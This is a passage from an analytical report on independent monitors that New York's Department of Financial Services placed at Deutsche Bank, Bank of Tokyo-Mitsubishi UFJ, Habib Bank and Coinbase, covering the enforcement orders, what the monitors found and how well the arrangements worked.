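| January 2017 | Russian mirror trades, 2011–early 2015 | $425 million | BSA/AML programmes affecting New York business | DFS | Up to two years |
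| June 2018 | Improper foreign-exchange trading, 2007–2013 | $205 million | No monitor; written plans | – | – |
| July 2020 | Jeffrey Epstein's accounts, 2013–2018; accounts for two foreign banks, until 2014 and 2015 | $150 million | No new monitor; DFS gave these failures to the 2017 monitor | – | Within the 2017 monitor's timetable |

### How a mirror trade moved money

The fullest public account of the Russian scheme is in the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39, 44 and 44-a*, which the bank signed on 30 January 2017. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose one person controls two companies, one in Moscow with 90 million roubles and one in Cyprus.

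1. The Moscow company buys a million shares in Sberbank, a large Russian bank, through Deutsche Bank's Moscow office. It pays 90 roubles a share, in roubles.
2. Later that day, the Cyprus company sells a million Sberbank shares to Deutsche Bank's London branch at the same price. At 30 roubles to the dollar, they are worth $3 million.
3. London pays the Cyprus company in dollars. The payment passes through Deutsche Bank Trust Company Americas (DBTCA), a New York subsidiary that DFS supervises.

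The two companies together own as many Sberbank shares as they did before, but their owner has 90 million fewer roubles in Russia and $3 million more in Cyprus, minus the bank's fees. If the Moscow company passes its new shares to the Cyprus company, the two can repeat the trades the next day.

The real orders were typically worth $2 million to $3 million. More than $10 billion left Russia through these trades and "one-legged" trades, in which Deutsche Bank handled only one half and another institution may have handled the other. At $3 million each, moving $10 billion would take more than 3,300 orders.

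The customers did not care which shares they traded. When Sberbank shares were unavailable, one customer immediately switched to Gazprom, the gas company. They often lost money because of the fees. DFS did not establish what the money was for, and the bank said it was unable to, but capital flight and tax evasion are obvious possibilities.

Each half of a mirror trade looks fairly ordinary by itself, and nobody in London or New York compared the halves. The same Moscow trader usually arranged both, and could enter the London half directly into London's books without effective review there. The bank had no automated system for monitoring suspicious securities trades. A reporting tool it owned could have shown both halves if somebody had set the right filters.

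The bank's information about its customers was also poor. It had no central store of customer files, so after it suspended one company, a related one could open an account and keep trading. At one point, a single lawyer in Moscow with no compliance background was head of compliance, head of legal and anti-money-laundering officer.

DBTCA's transaction monitoring produced an alert about one of the companies in early 2014. Staff there asked another European bank what it knew about the company. That bank had already asked Deutsche Bank in London the same question and was still waiting for a reply. A few days later, the supervisor of Deutsche Bank's Moscow desk, who was helping to run the scheme, sent it a reassuring one. Relying on this reply, the European bank told DBTCA that it had no adverse information. Deutsche Bank's own Moscow desk had in effect answered DBTCA's question. When the European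 bank noticed the contradiction and contacted a senior investigator at DBTCA, the investigator never replied, later explaining that they had "too many jobs".

### What the 2017 monitor had to review

The new monitor was to review the BSA/AML programmes that affected business through DBTCA or the New York branch, and to report on:

- the weaknesses in corporate governance that had let the mirror trades continue, and whether later reforms were likely to help
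- the thoroughness of the bank's global BSA/AML programmes
- reporting lines and the staffing of compliance teams around the world, including the competence of the people in them
- the changes the bank was planning or had recently made
- any further corrective measures it needed

This mandate was broader than that of Standard Chartered's monitor, whose work centred on the New York branch. It suited the case, because the worst failures had been in Moscow and London. The bank had to give the monitor access to staff and records wherever they were, as far as local law allowed. But the list does not specifically call for a test on historical transactions like the one that exposed Standard Chartered's faulty software, though a "comprehensive review" could include one.

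DFS also set a procedure for disagreements. The bank had 45 days after the monitor's report to object to a recommendation and 60 days to submit a plan for improvement. The bank could not ignore a recommendation, but if it objected, DFS would decide the matter after consulting the monitor. The monitor would then oversee the improvements.

### Several monitors at once

Deutsche Bank had other outside reviewers besides those from DFS. Its criminal settlement over benchmarks required a corporate monitor for three years (US Department of Justice, *United States v. DB Group Services (UK) Limited (and Deutsche Bank AG)*). The Federal Reserve's own sanctions order of November 2015 added annual reviews by an independent third party. In October 2016 a federal court appointed another monitor to help the bank properly report its trades in swaps, a type of derivative, to the Commodity Futures Trading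 Commission (CFTC 2020). BloombergQuint's *Deutsche Bank Ends N.Y. Mirror-Trade Probe for $425 Million* counted the 2017 DFS monitor as the bank's sixth in the United States.

Some of this was probably unavoidable, because an expert in swap reporting may know little about money laundering. But the DFS monitors of November 2015 and January 2017 had very similar assignments. Both were to review the BSA/AML programmes behind the bank's New York business, although the earlier one also covered sanctions. When DFS ordered the second review, it said that it would consider widening the job of one of the "two existing independent monitors" at the bank. (These were presumably the two from 2015. If so, the November monitor's one-year term had either started late or run over.)

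Keeping one firm would have saved the bank some work, as at Standard Chartered, but a new firm would have no stake in defending the earlier monitor's conclusions. DFS apparently chose a new team. Byrne's *Legal monitors tell Deutsche to quit Russia* identified the monitors as two lawyers at the Chicago law firm Jenner & Block who had been working with the bank since 2017.

BaFin, the German financial regulator, appointed its own anti-money-laundering monitor at the bank in 2018. It later extended the monitor's mandate to October 2024 and threatened to fine the bank over deficiencies in transaction monitoring, then withdrew the monitor, according to AML Intelligence's *German regulator withdraws AML monitor from Deutsche Bank*. US federal prosecutors concluded in February 2022 that the bank had breached a later agreement with them by reporting allegations about its asset manager, DWS, too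 late. The bank then agreed to keep an existing federal monitor until February 2023 (Willkie 2022).

With this many reviewers, each can reasonably assume that another is responsible for any problem outside its own mandate. This is a risk of the arrangement, but I have no evidence that it happened at Deutsche Bank.

### Which violations happened under a monitor

Most of the conduct in the later orders ended before the first DFS monitor could have started work. The mirror trades ended in February 2015, two months before the first of the five orders. Hamblin (2018), in *NYDFS fines Deutsche Bank US$205 million over FX*, places the foreign-exchange misconduct between 2007 and 2013.

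The 2020 order is more complicated because it covers three relationships. One was with FBME, a bank incorporated in Tanzania that did much of its business in Cyprus. Deutsche Bank handled $618 billion in dollar payments for FBME and dropped it in July 2014, within three days of the US Treasury naming FBME a primary money-laundering concern. This relationship also ended before there were any monitors.

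Deutsche Bank also had a relationship with the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. It cleared more than $267 billion for the branch between 2007 and October 2015, even though it gave the branch its highest possible risk score in 2010. A senior compliance official drafted a memo in November 2013 that found a "basis for closure", but apparently never sent it. The relationship continued for a few months after the April 2015 order, but the monitor under that order dealt with reforms after the benchmark scandal. The order for a money-laundering monitor came a month after Deutsche Bank closed the accounts.

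The financier Jeffrey Epstein was a Deutsche Bank client from August 2013 until December 2018. He had already served a prison sentence after pleading guilty to charges that included soliciting a minor for prostitution. NYDFS found that the bank classed him as high-risk from the start but did not look for the kinds of payments that should have concerned it given his history.

In early 2015 a committee that reviewed risks to the bank's reputation agreed to keep Epstein, on conditions that included monitoring his accounts for unusual or suspicious activity. Most of the staff who managed his accounts never learned of the conditions. A compliance officer who did know of them took "unusual" to mean unusual for Epstein. The results can be seen in several decisions after DFS had begun to order money-laundering monitors:

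- In March 2017 an analyst cleared an alert about payments to a Russian model and a Russian publicity agent because such activity was "normal for this client".
- In July 2017 compliance staff suspected that Epstein's lawyer was splitting cash withdrawals to avoid reports to the Treasury. The lawyer denied it, and they let the withdrawals continue.
- In May 2018 a compliance officer asked about payments to women with accounts at a Russian bank. Epstein's accountant replied that the money was for a friend's tuition, and the bank cleared the transaction.

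The bank finally ended the relationship after the *Miami Herald* published an article about Epstein's plea deal in November 2018.

These failures seem to fall within the remit of both money-laundering monitors, which included how the bank handled risky customers. DFS named the New York branch and DBTCA as parties to the 2020 order too. However, a monitor reviewing a global bank's programmes has no particular reason to open one rich client's file. A monitor could have sampled high-risk clients and checked whether the committee's conditions had reached the people who handled their accounts. This check might well have missed Epstein, but if conditions often failed to reach those people, it should have found some cases. The 2020 order does not say whether anyone ran such a check, and it does not credit a monitor with discovering the problem.

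### Whether the monitors changed the bank

The repeated DFS orders are weak evidence that the monitors failed. The sanctions order came about nine years after the conduct ended, and the foreign-exchange order about five. Several of the violations were also in different businesses, and one would not expect a monitor for benchmark rates to catch a private client's suspicious withdrawals. Only the Epstein case clearly overlapped with a monitor who had a relevant mandate.

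I find the Federal Reserve's evidence more troubling. Based on examinations since 2018, the Fed found in its July 2023 *Order to Cease and Desist* that Deutsche Bank had made insufficient progress under two orders the Fed had issued in 2015 and 2017. The weak areas included customer due diligence, transaction monitoring, suspicious activity reporting and the bank's help with independent third-party reviews. The Fed fined the bank $186 million, of which $140 million was for violating the earlier orders and the rest for the Danske relationship.

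These were largely the controls that the 2017 DFS monitor was supposed to review, and that monitor was at the bank for at least the first two and a half years of the period. In a statement quoted in Willkie (2023), the bank blamed the action partly on "historic tardiness in adhering to older enforcement actions and agreements". Whatever the monitors recommended, the bank was making repairs more slowly than its regulators expected.

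Some evidence suggests that the monitors helped. DFS found in 2017 that the bank had not begun "genuine reform" of its customer checks until 2016, roughly when the first money-laundering monitor would have started work. In 2020 DFS credited the bank with spending heavily on its controls, cutting the number of high-risk clients and cooperating with the monitor. The Federal Reserve also acknowledged some recent progress. But the bank had started its own investigation of the mirror trades in March 2015, and it was under pressure from several authorities, so the monitors may not deserve much of the credit.

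My guess is that the monitors helped somewhat and that the bank would have moved even more slowly without them. Doing much better than a guess would require the monitors' reports, or a similar bank without a monitor to compare it with.

### The advice to leave Russia

One of the monitors' recommendations did become public, through a leak. Byrne relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two Jenner & Block lawyers had urged senior executives to leave Russia completely, because they thought better controls could not make up for the risk that certain Russian clients posed. The report relied on one person familiar with the communications and came out after the FinCEN Files, a 2020 leak of banks' suspicious activity reports. According to Kyiv Post's summary of the *Wall Street Journal* story, the bank's executives wanted to expand in Russia at the time.

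This is the clearest public sign of friction between the bank and its monitors. The recommendation was also unusually ambitious, since it asked the bank to give up a whole country rather than repair a system. The monitors could only recommend this and tell DFS. DFS could have decided the matter through the objection procedure in the 2017 order, but there is no public sign that it did.

The bank stayed in Russia for the time being. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and other large banks had begun to pull out, it announced that it was winding down its remaining Russian business (Fortune (2022)). It said it had already reduced its exposure substantially since 2014. The invasion explains the timing much better than the monitors' advice does, although the advice looks good in hindsight.

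### What remains confidential

The monitors' reports, the bank's improvement plans and any objections it made to recommendations are still secret. Scantling asked DFS in February 2017 for the engagement letters, action plans and reports of the April 2015 monitor (*Deutsche Bank*, 2017). DFS answered this together with many similar requests about other banks, and the released correspondence includes no monitor's report.

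It is unclear even when the 2017 monitorship ended. The term was at most two years, though DFS could extend it if the bank failed to cooperate. If the monitor started in 2017, the term should have ended by 2019. Yet the monitor was still there in July 2020, when DFS was praising the bank's cooperation. Perhaps the bank had agreed to an extension. In the 2020 order, the bank acknowledged that DFS could extend the monitorship again at its sole discretion, whether or not the bank cooperated. Neither DFS nor the bank appears to have announced when the monitor left or whether the monitor was satisfied with the repairs.

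## Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ and Habib Bank: leaving the Department's supervision

Standard Chartered and Deutsche Bank kept their New York branches under DFS supervision, so DFS could keep extending monitorships and issuing new orders. In 2017 two other foreign banks left DFS supervision. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ (BTMU), Japan's largest bank, exchanged its state licence for a federal one and kept operating at the same addresses. Habib Bank, Pakistan's largest, agreed to close its New York branch. Each bank had an independent consultant working under a DFS order when it decided to leave.

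### The PwC report and BTMU's two orders

BTMU's first case resembled Standard Chartered's. From 2002 to 2007, staff in Tokyo removed the names of sanctioned parties from dollar payment messages before sending them to New York. The bank estimated that about 28,000 of these payments, worth roughly $100 billion, involved Iran. In June 2013 it agreed to pay DFS $250 million and to hire an independent consultant to review the New York branch's sanctions compliance. DFS's court papers date the order 19 June, while the bank's announcement dates it 20 June. In that announcement, *BTMU Reaches Settlement with New York State Department of Financial Services* (2013), the bank stressed that it had found the payments itself in 2007, stopped them and told its regulators. It had settled with OFAC in 2012 for a much smaller sum, according to American Banker's *Lawsky's Bank of Tokyo Action Could Unsettle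 Regulators Globally*.

The estimate of 28,000 payments was an extrapolation. BTMU had told DFS that many of the old messages were unavailable, and suggested working from a review by the accounting firm PwC that covered a single year, April 2006 to March 2007. DFS relied on that review when it settled. Soon afterwards, it obtained evidence that PwC had altered the report at the bank's request.

*Defendant Superintendent Maria Vullo's Answer, Defenses, and Counterclaims* (2018), which DFS filed in a lawsuit with the bank, describes the changes. In May 2008, a month before PwC finished, BTMU showed it the written instructions for removing names. PwC drafted a sentence saying it would have used a different approach if it had known about the instructions at the start. Senior compliance and legal managers at the bank demanded that PwC remove the sentence. The final report said instead that the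 instructions would not have affected the completeness of the data.

PwC had also recommended a forensic investigation of the bank's payments. BTMU refused, gave the job to its own auditors, and had PwC delete the recommendation. A compliance manager also asked PwC to leave out the English translation of the instructions, because the exact words "might cause unnecessary concern to the regulators".

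These changes look worse than most of the changes DFS complained about at Promontory, the consultant on Standard Chartered's payments. A reader of the final report could not tell that PwC had doubted its own method, even though DFS was using that method's results to judge the size of the case.

PwC settled with DFS on 18 August 2014. It paid $25 million, and its regulatory advisory unit accepted a two-year suspension from certain consulting work for New York-regulated banks (Reuters' *PwC settles with New York regulator over work with Bank of Tokyo*). The agreement faulted PwC's objectivity, integrity and autonomy but apparently found no violation of law, as Posner (2014) noted. PwC replied that its report had disclosed the relevant facts it learned after its search, according to a statement carried by Investment Executive. This is partly true, since the report did mention the instructions,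 but it called them "written" where the drafts had said "special", and it left out most of PwC's discussion of what the bank had done with them.

BTMU signed its second order on 18 November 2014 and paid another $315 million. The 2013 order had settled only the conduct the bank had disclosed, so DFS could take further action. BTMU admitted that it had misled DFS in reaching the first settlement. It agreed to move its American anti-money-laundering and sanctions compliance programmes to New York, and DFS could keep the consultant for 18 more months. The consultant would also test compliance programmes abroad related to payments through New York.

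### What the consultant found abroad

The consultant was Kroll, an investigations firm that DFS had approved. Its work was so similar to a monitor's that DFS called it both a consultant and a monitor in the 2018 filing. Most of the public information about Kroll's findings comes from that filing, and BTMU never admitted the allegations.

BTMU screened payments with a sanctions filter called HotScan. In March 2016, shortly before Kroll was due to visit the Singapore branch, the bank told Kroll about two faults there. Customers could enter four lines of details about the recipient and a country code on a fifth, but the bank's core system had room for only four lines. Since 2007, if a customer used all four, the country code had been lost before HotScan could check it. The branch's menu of countries also omitted North Korea, and the option for unlisted countries did not trigger the filter.

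The bank then found similar problems at 31 or more other foreign branches. In Ho Chi Minh City, customers entered two-letter country codes, which the filter did not check because it ignored any word of fewer than three letters. The New York branch's filter had the same fault for individual customers' wire transfers from 2013 to April 2016.

The order's foreign scope mattered. Standard Chartered's monitor had worked mainly on the New York branch, but Kroll could go to Singapore. BTMU discovered the Vietnamese problem in July 2016 but did not tell Kroll until December, days before Kroll was to arrive. The prospect of the visit seems to have been enough to make the bank disclose it.

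According to DFS, the bank also began to obstruct Kroll:

- An internal audit in 2016 found that the temporary repairs had failed at several branches, including six in China. In January 2017 compliance officials told Kroll that the repairs had passed their tests.
- The bank dismissed its chief compliance officer for the Americas, effective 31 March 2017. Kroll had described him as almost the only consistent voice in the bank for strong controls.
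- From April 2017, employees had to notify the regulatory affairs office before speaking to Kroll about dollar payments or American sanctions, and somebody from that office had to attend.

These are serious charges, but nobody tested them at a trial. The April rule may have had an innocent purpose, since companies under investigation often want a record of what their staff say. It would still have discouraged an employee from telling Kroll something the bank wanted to hide.

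### The switch to a federal licence

By autumn 2017, DFS and BTMU were exchanging drafts of an order that would keep Kroll in place much longer. DFS was also preparing further enforcement action. On 30 October the bank applied to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the US Treasury that licenses and supervises national banks. Federal law allows a foreign bank to convert a state-licensed branch into a federal one with the Comptroller's approval.

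The OCC approved the conversion on 7 November, eight days later. *Conditional Approval #1182a* (OCC, 2017) records the bank's reasons. BTMU and a sister bank had seven state-licensed offices in four states, and their group owned a national bank in California that the OCC already supervised, so putting all of them under the OCC would simplify matters. That is a sensible reason to convert, but it does not explain why the bank applied during an investigation.

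The approval was also unusually fast. UBS, the Swiss bank, had applied for a similar conversion in November 2016 and waited until 30 March 2017 for approval. Bloomberg's *New York Battles 'Invalid' Regulator Switch by Tokyo Bank* reported that the acting Comptroller, Keith Noreika, had done legal work for BTMU in private practice. An OCC spokesman said the licence fully met the legal standards.

DFS's examiners had to leave the New York office on the day of the conversion. On 8 November the bank ended Kroll's engagement and asked Kroll's staff to leave the Tokyo headquarters.

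As a condition of approval, BTMU had to sign a federal order based on its old orders within five business days, which it did on 9 November. It also had to agree in advance to accept any further enforcement action the OCC took over money laundering or sanctions. But the OCC now judged whether the bank had complied, and the firm that had spent years testing the bank's systems was no longer involved.

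### Whether the state orders survived

On 8 November DFS issued its own order, claiming the power to investigate and prosecute anything BTMU had done before the conversion, and to keep supervising the bank until the federal licences took legal effect. BTMU sued the superintendent, Maria Vullo, in federal court in Manhattan the same day.

The bank based its argument on "visitorial" powers, an old term for a supervisor's right to inspect a bank and make it obey the law. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Bank Of Tokyo Mitsubishi Sues DFS*, BTMU argued in its complaint that only the OCC could exercise these powers over a federally licensed branch. It cited *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that states may not significantly impair the OCC's authority over national banks. On this view, the consent orders could not keep DFS in charge, because the federal licence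 had ended the state's right to supervise, and a consultant who inspects the branch and reports to DFS is doing a state supervisor's work. The OCC took the same position on state supervision in its approval letter.

DFS first argued that the federal licences were invalid. It called the OCC's decision arbitrary and capricious, and later said that the law and the OCC's own licensing manual required the Department's approval (American Banker's *Bank of Tokyo charter switch was 'regulatory arbitrage,' Vullo says*). If the licences were invalid, BTMU was still a New York licensee and the orders were fully in force. But the OCC was not a party to the case, and according to Bloomberg, Vullo could not use the case to reverse the switch.

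DFS also argued, independently of its first argument, that a new licence could not remove BTMU's liability for promises it had already broken. The bank had promised in two written agreements to cooperate with the consultant, and section 44 of the Banking Law penalises breaches of such agreements. Every violation that DFS charged had happened by 7 November 2017, while BTMU undoubtedly held a New York licence.

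DFS seems to have had a stronger argument here. The Supreme Court had held in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) that states can sue national banks in court to enforce valid state laws but cannot inspect them as supervisors. DFS's counterclaims for penalties looked like such a suit. Its request for a declaration that it could also try BTMU in its own hearing was harder to justify under that ruling.

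Kroll's position was weaker still. DFS complained that BTMU had "fired" Kroll by changing regulators, but it did not ask the court to reinstate Kroll or list the dismissal on 8 November among the breaches. Its claims about Kroll all concerned earlier obstruction. DFS may have chosen this approach to limit the case to conduct under the New York licence. Even if it had won every counterclaim, it would have obtained penalties for past conduct but no reviewer to monitor the bank afterwards.

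### The 2019 settlement

The parties settled on 24 June 2019. The bank, by then called MUFG Bank, paid $33 million, and neither side admitted wrongdoing. According to Orrick's *Japanese bank pays $33 million to settle NYDFS claims of weak BSA/AML* (2019), DFS released the bank from any further obligations under the 2013 and 2014 orders and promised not to try to exercise any supervisory, regulatory or enforcement authority over the bank or its branches. MUFG (2019) added that DFS would not challenge the federal licences and that the payment was not a penalty.

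DFS had never put a total on its claims. A single violation lasting the nearly three years from the second order to the conversion would have cost about $5 million at the lowest daily rate in section 44 and $27 million at the middle rate. The highest rate would have brought the penalty to about $271 million, but it required a threat to the bank's soundness, which DFS would have struggled to show at a bank with $2.6 trillion in assets. So $33 million was not a trivial price for the alleged breaches, though it was small compared with the $565 million that BTMU had paid while DFS still controlled its licence.

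DFS gave up its authority over the bank in the settlement, so Vullo's successor, Linda Lacewell, described the agreement generously when she said it reaffirmed New York's authority to protect its financial markets (ACFCS's *Japan's Largest Bank Pays NYDFS $33 Million*). The $33 million payment suggests that BTMU saw some risk in the claims about its past conduct, although the bank said it paid to avoid the burden of long litigation.

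Because the case settled, the court did not decide the main legal questions: whether the OCC needed DFS's consent, whether DFS could punish a former licensee in its own hearings, and whether a state order, or the consultant appointed under it, can bind a bank after conversion. DFS's release of the old obligations is weak evidence that they still existed in 2019, because lawyers routinely write releases to cover claims that their clients think worthless.

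The bank still faced enforcement under federal supervision. In February 2019, after a full examination, the OCC announced a new order against the bank's New York, Chicago and Los Angeles branches over anti-money-laundering controls that had been deficient since June 2016 (OCC, 2019). That period overlaps with Kroll's work, so the order gives some support to DFS's view that the bank's compliance was poor. The OCC did not impose a fine, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *MUFG Bank Enters Into Consent Order With US Regulator*.

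### Habib Bank closes its branch

Habib had operated in New York since 1978 and had only one American branch. In 2006 it promised regulators that it would improve its compliance, but an examination in 2015 found that its compliance had deteriorated further. That December it signed a consent order with DFS. The Express Tribune reported that the order required extensive compliance improvements and a lookback, an independent consultant's review of the branch's dollar payments from October 2014 through March 2015.

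A 2016 examination also went badly. In August 2017 DFS charged Habib with 53 violations and sought more than $629 million. One charge concerned a "good guys" list of customers whose payments could skip screening. More than $250 million had allegedly passed through the branch this way (*New York DFS Seeks over $629 Million from Bank for AML Violations*). DFS said the list included an identified terrorist and an international arms dealer (American Banker, *Pakistan's top bank to pay $225 million, end U.S. operations*).

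Habib said it would fight the penalty and give up its licence. Its chief executive, quoted by Profit, admitted mistakes but called the proposed fine disproportionate. DFS was seeking almost twice the $327 million that Habib had earned after tax the previous year.

A bank that has decided to leave has little reason to fear losing its licence, so DFS used the surrender as leverage. On 24 August 2017 it issued two further orders, one widening the lookback and the other setting conditions for the surrender. A hearing on the charges was scheduled for 27 September.

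The two sides settled on 7 September. Habib agreed to pay $225 million, a little over a third of the proposed penalty, and admitted failing to maintain an effective compliance programme and accurate books (Paul, Weiss (2017)). It could surrender its licence only after meeting the conditions in a separate order meant to ensure an orderly wind-down.

The consultant's lookback also expanded from the original six months of payments to include the year before and the 28 months after. In total, it covered payments from October 2013 through July 2017. Habib had to keep the consultant until the review was complete, even if this took longer than surrendering the licence (The Asian Banker's *Department of Financial Services fines Habib Bank and its New York branch*).

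Habib's consultant could thus keep working after the bank's licence ended, while Kroll lost its role at BTMU within a day of that bank's conversion. Habib had agreed to keep its consultant, and no federal supervisor was taking over the branch. The consultant's task was also easier to continue after the closure, because old payments can be reviewed once a branch has shut, whereas testing whether a bank's current systems work requires continued access to them.

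DFS would have had trouble enforcing the promise later, because it would have had no branch to suspend and most of the bank's business was in Pakistan. Habib presumably had other reasons to cooperate. It would still need foreign banks to handle dollar payments for its customers, and they might have refused a bank that had left New York with the charges unresolved.

### The value of a licence as leverage

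The strength of a threat to revoke a licence depends on how much the company needs that particular licence. BTMU needed to clear dollars, and a federal licence let it do so just as well. Habib had decided that it could manage without a New York branch, so DFS had to rely on the fine and its control over the terms of departure. DFS kept the $565 million that BTMU had already paid, but it could no longer make the bank finish its remedial work to the Department's satisfaction.

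Bloomberg reported in early 2018 that the chief executive of at least one European bank had also discussed a move to federal supervision because of DFS's penalties. Later that year the new Comptroller, Joseph Otting, was openly courting foreign banks, and Vullo accused the OCC of luring them with light supervision (Bloomberg's *New York Bank Regulator Blasts OCC's Bid to Lure Foreign Banks*). A regulator that expects its largest licensees to leave if it presses them too hard may press them less, even if few ever leave.

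Still, Standard Chartered and Deutsche Bank both signed further DFS orders after BTMU's conversion. A bank that converts must persuade the OCC to take it, usually has to accept the old requirements again, and may end up in court with its former supervisor. For a bank that has nearly finished its repairs, completing them is probably easier. The formal notices that DFS introduced in 2025 make completing them somewhat more attractive, though Mayer Brown reports that the Department discourages requests from companies that do not clearly qualify. BTMU had no such notice to work towards in 2017. It had been under DFS orders for more than four years, and the draft under discussion would have kept Kroll there for longer.

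## Coinbase, Ocwen and Block: monitors at companies that are not banks

DFS has also placed monitors in companies that are not banks. Coinbase, whose virtual currency trading platform has more than 100 million users, signed a consent order in January 2023, about nine months after a DFS monitor began working there. Ocwen, which collects mortgage payments for lenders and investors, had two monitors under orders from 2012 and 2014. Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, agreed to a monitor in 2025. In each case, DFS found that the company had grown much faster than its compliance staff and software.

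### The virtual currency licence

DFS supervises Coinbase under rules it wrote itself. In 2015 it adopted these rules (23 NYCRR Part 200) and became the first financial regulator to license virtual currency businesses. The legislature had passed no statute on virtual currency, so DFS relied on its general rule-making powers under the Financial Services Law.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* with Coinbase lists the activities that require the licence commonly called a BitLicense. They include transmitting virtual currency, holding it for others, exchanging it for customers and issuing it, if the business involves New York or a New York resident. A company can get a limited purpose trust charter instead. BitLicense holders also need a money transmitter licence.

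The examination clause, section 200.13, closely follows section 36 of the Banking Law, which applies to banks. A licensee must permit and assist an examination at least once every two calendar years, and at any other time the superintendent wants one. Examiners can also look at the licensee's activities outside New York if these might affect the licensed business.

DFS thus obtained by regulation much the same access to virtual currency companies that the legislature had given it to banks. The licence made this possible, because a company that wanted New York customers had to accept the conditions attached to it. Coinbase also signed a supervisory agreement when it received its two licences in January 2017, in which it agreed to the Department's oversight. (Whether DFS could write similar rules for AI developers is a separate legal question.)

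Licensees must follow several other DFS regulations, including Part 504, which requires money transmitters to test their transaction monitoring systems before and after they go live, and to keep documents that describe their current detection scenarios. Standard Chartered had failed on both points in 2014.

### How Coinbase fell behind

DFS began an examination of Coinbase in May 2020 that covered the 18 months to the end of 2019. That September, it sent the company a report of significant deficiencies in customer checks, transaction monitoring and sanctions screening. Coinbase had not done an adequate annual money-laundering risk assessment since 2017, and it could not show that anyone had validated its monitoring system.

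DFS required Coinbase to hire an independent consultant, who reported in February 2021. The company then adopted a remediation plan and carried out part of it.

Meanwhile, Coinbase's business was growing at a rate that DFS called "dramatic and unexpected". Compared with January 2020, fifteen times as many customers signed up in May 2021, and customers made twenty-five times as many transactions in November 2021. More transactions produced more alerts, and by the end of 2021 Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old. More than 14,000 customers were also waiting for enhanced due diligence, the closer checks that a company must make on riskier customers.

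The consultant's report was probably out of date within months. It assessed a compliance programme at the start of 2021, and a repair plan designed for the company's size at the time would have been too small by the end of the year.

Some of the resulting risks were serious. In the spring of 2021, someone claiming to work for a corporation opened a Coinbase account in its name without its permission. The person asked Coinbase to raise the account's daily withdrawal limit fiftyfold, and Coinbase agreed even though the account had never been active. In a single day, the person moved more than $150 million from the corporation's bank account into the Coinbase account, converted it into virtual currency and sent it off the platform. Coinbase found out six days later, when the corporation's bank called. Law enforcement eventually recovered the money.

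### A monitor before any settlement

DFS opened an enforcement investigation into Coinbase in 2021. On 10 February 2022, while the investigation was still under way, DFS and Coinbase signed a memorandum of understanding that required the company to accept an independent monitor. DFS would choose the monitor, who would assess the compliance programme and help Coinbase repair it. The monitor started in April.

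For this step, the consent order cites only the memorandum and no statute. The order itself rests on sections 39 and 44 of the Banking Law and section 408 of the Financial Services Law, which covers penalties. So DFS did not claim that it could install a monitor during an investigation without the company's agreement.

DFS had strong leverage to get Coinbase's agreement, though, because it was investigating the company and could revoke both of its licences. When they settled, DFS counted the company's willingness to sign the memorandum and its work with the monitor as reasons for leniency.

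A signed memorandum is probably enforceable too, as a written agreement under section 44. Paxos is a virtual currency company that issues stablecoins (virtual currencies with a fixed value, usually one dollar). In its August 2025 *Consent Order* with Paxos, DFS treated the breach of a 2020 letter agreement as a violation of section 44, even though the agreement did not stem from an earlier consent order.

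Appointing a monitor before a settlement gets an outsider into the company sooner, but the public learns less. If DFS had waited for the settlement, nobody from outside would have started until 2023, after Coinbase's worst problems in late 2021 and 2022. Coinbase disclosed the investigation in a securities filing on 25 February 2022, two weeks after signing the memorandum. According to Willkie (2022), it told investors that it had "undertaken initial remedial measures", which gives little hint of a monitor.

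### The alerts that contractors cleared

In late 2021 Coinbase had told DFS that it could clear the backlog of alerts by the end of February 2022. It hired more than a thousand outside contractors to do so. In April, the month the monitor started, Coinbase reported to DFS that the backlog was gone.

Much of the contractors' work was bad. Coinbase had not trained them properly or kept track of who attended the training, and at first it had no system for auditing the contractors' own quality control. Its quality assurance staff found serious problems in March. In May Coinbase hired an audit firm to check three contractors who had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. The auditors reported in July that more than half of the alerts they had sampled failed the check. In a sample of 186 alerts of one kind handled by one contractor, 96 percent failed.

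Coinbase did not tell DFS about any of this until July, so for about three months DFS had an assurance from Coinbase that the company itself had good reason to doubt.

According to the order, Coinbase's own staff and the audit firm made these discoveries. The monitor had only just arrived and seems to have mattered more in the review that followed. In July Coinbase decided to review again the roughly 11,000 alerts that the worst contractor had cleared. In August, after discussing the problem with the monitor, it added about 41,000 alerts from another contractor, who had a 73 percent failure rate in a sample of one kind of alert. Coinbase might have expanded the review without the monitor, but it would have been tempted to stop at 11,000.

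The episode also shows that a compliance figure can easily mislead. Anyone who tracked only the number of open alerts would have thought the problem was solved in April. Somebody had to reopen closed alerts and check the first reviewer's decisions to find out that it wasn't.

The monitor reported to DFS in August 2022 that Coinbase had made progress but still had deficiencies. Coinbase and the monitor then drew up another repair plan.

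### The settlement and what followed

DFS announced the settlement on 4 January 2023. Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and to spend at least $50 million more on its compliance programme within 24 months. White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million* describes the terms as far heavier than those in DFS's first virtual currency case, against Robinhood Crypto five months earlier. It attributes the difference to Coinbase's size and the extent of its failures.

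A minimum budget is a slightly odd remedy, since a company can spend a lot on bad work, as Coinbase had with its contractors. To guard against this, DFS required Coinbase to submit a spending plan for approval within 60 days and report on it every quarter. DFS could refuse to count spending it thought inappropriate and take any of the minimum left unspent after two years.

The monitor would stay for another twelve months, which DFS could extend at its sole discretion, and then submit a final report. Coinbase could count the monitor's fees towards the $50 million it already had to spend on compliance, which made a longer stay less costly for the company.

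It is unclear when or how the monitorship ended. Without an extension, the term would have ended in January 2024. In its annual report for 2023, Coinbase described the settlement as a $50 million penalty and a commitment to invest $50 million by the end of 2024, without mentioning the monitor. Neither side seems to have published the final report or announced the monitor's departure.

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* raises some doubt about how thorough the repairs were. It concerns Coinbase Europe, which relied on its sister company Coinbase, Inc., the company in the New York case, to run its transaction monitoring. The Irish regulator found failures between April 2021 and March 2025, a period that includes all of the known monitorship. Five of the 21 high-risk detection scenarios did not work fully as intended because of data configuration errors.

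This does not prove that the monitor missed anything. The faulty scenarios may have run for only part of those four years, and a monitor for New York might reasonably have left European customers to others. But the monitored company ran the faulty system, and Standard Chartered's monitor had found the same general kind of fault by testing scenarios one by one.

### Ocwen: no new business until the repairs worked

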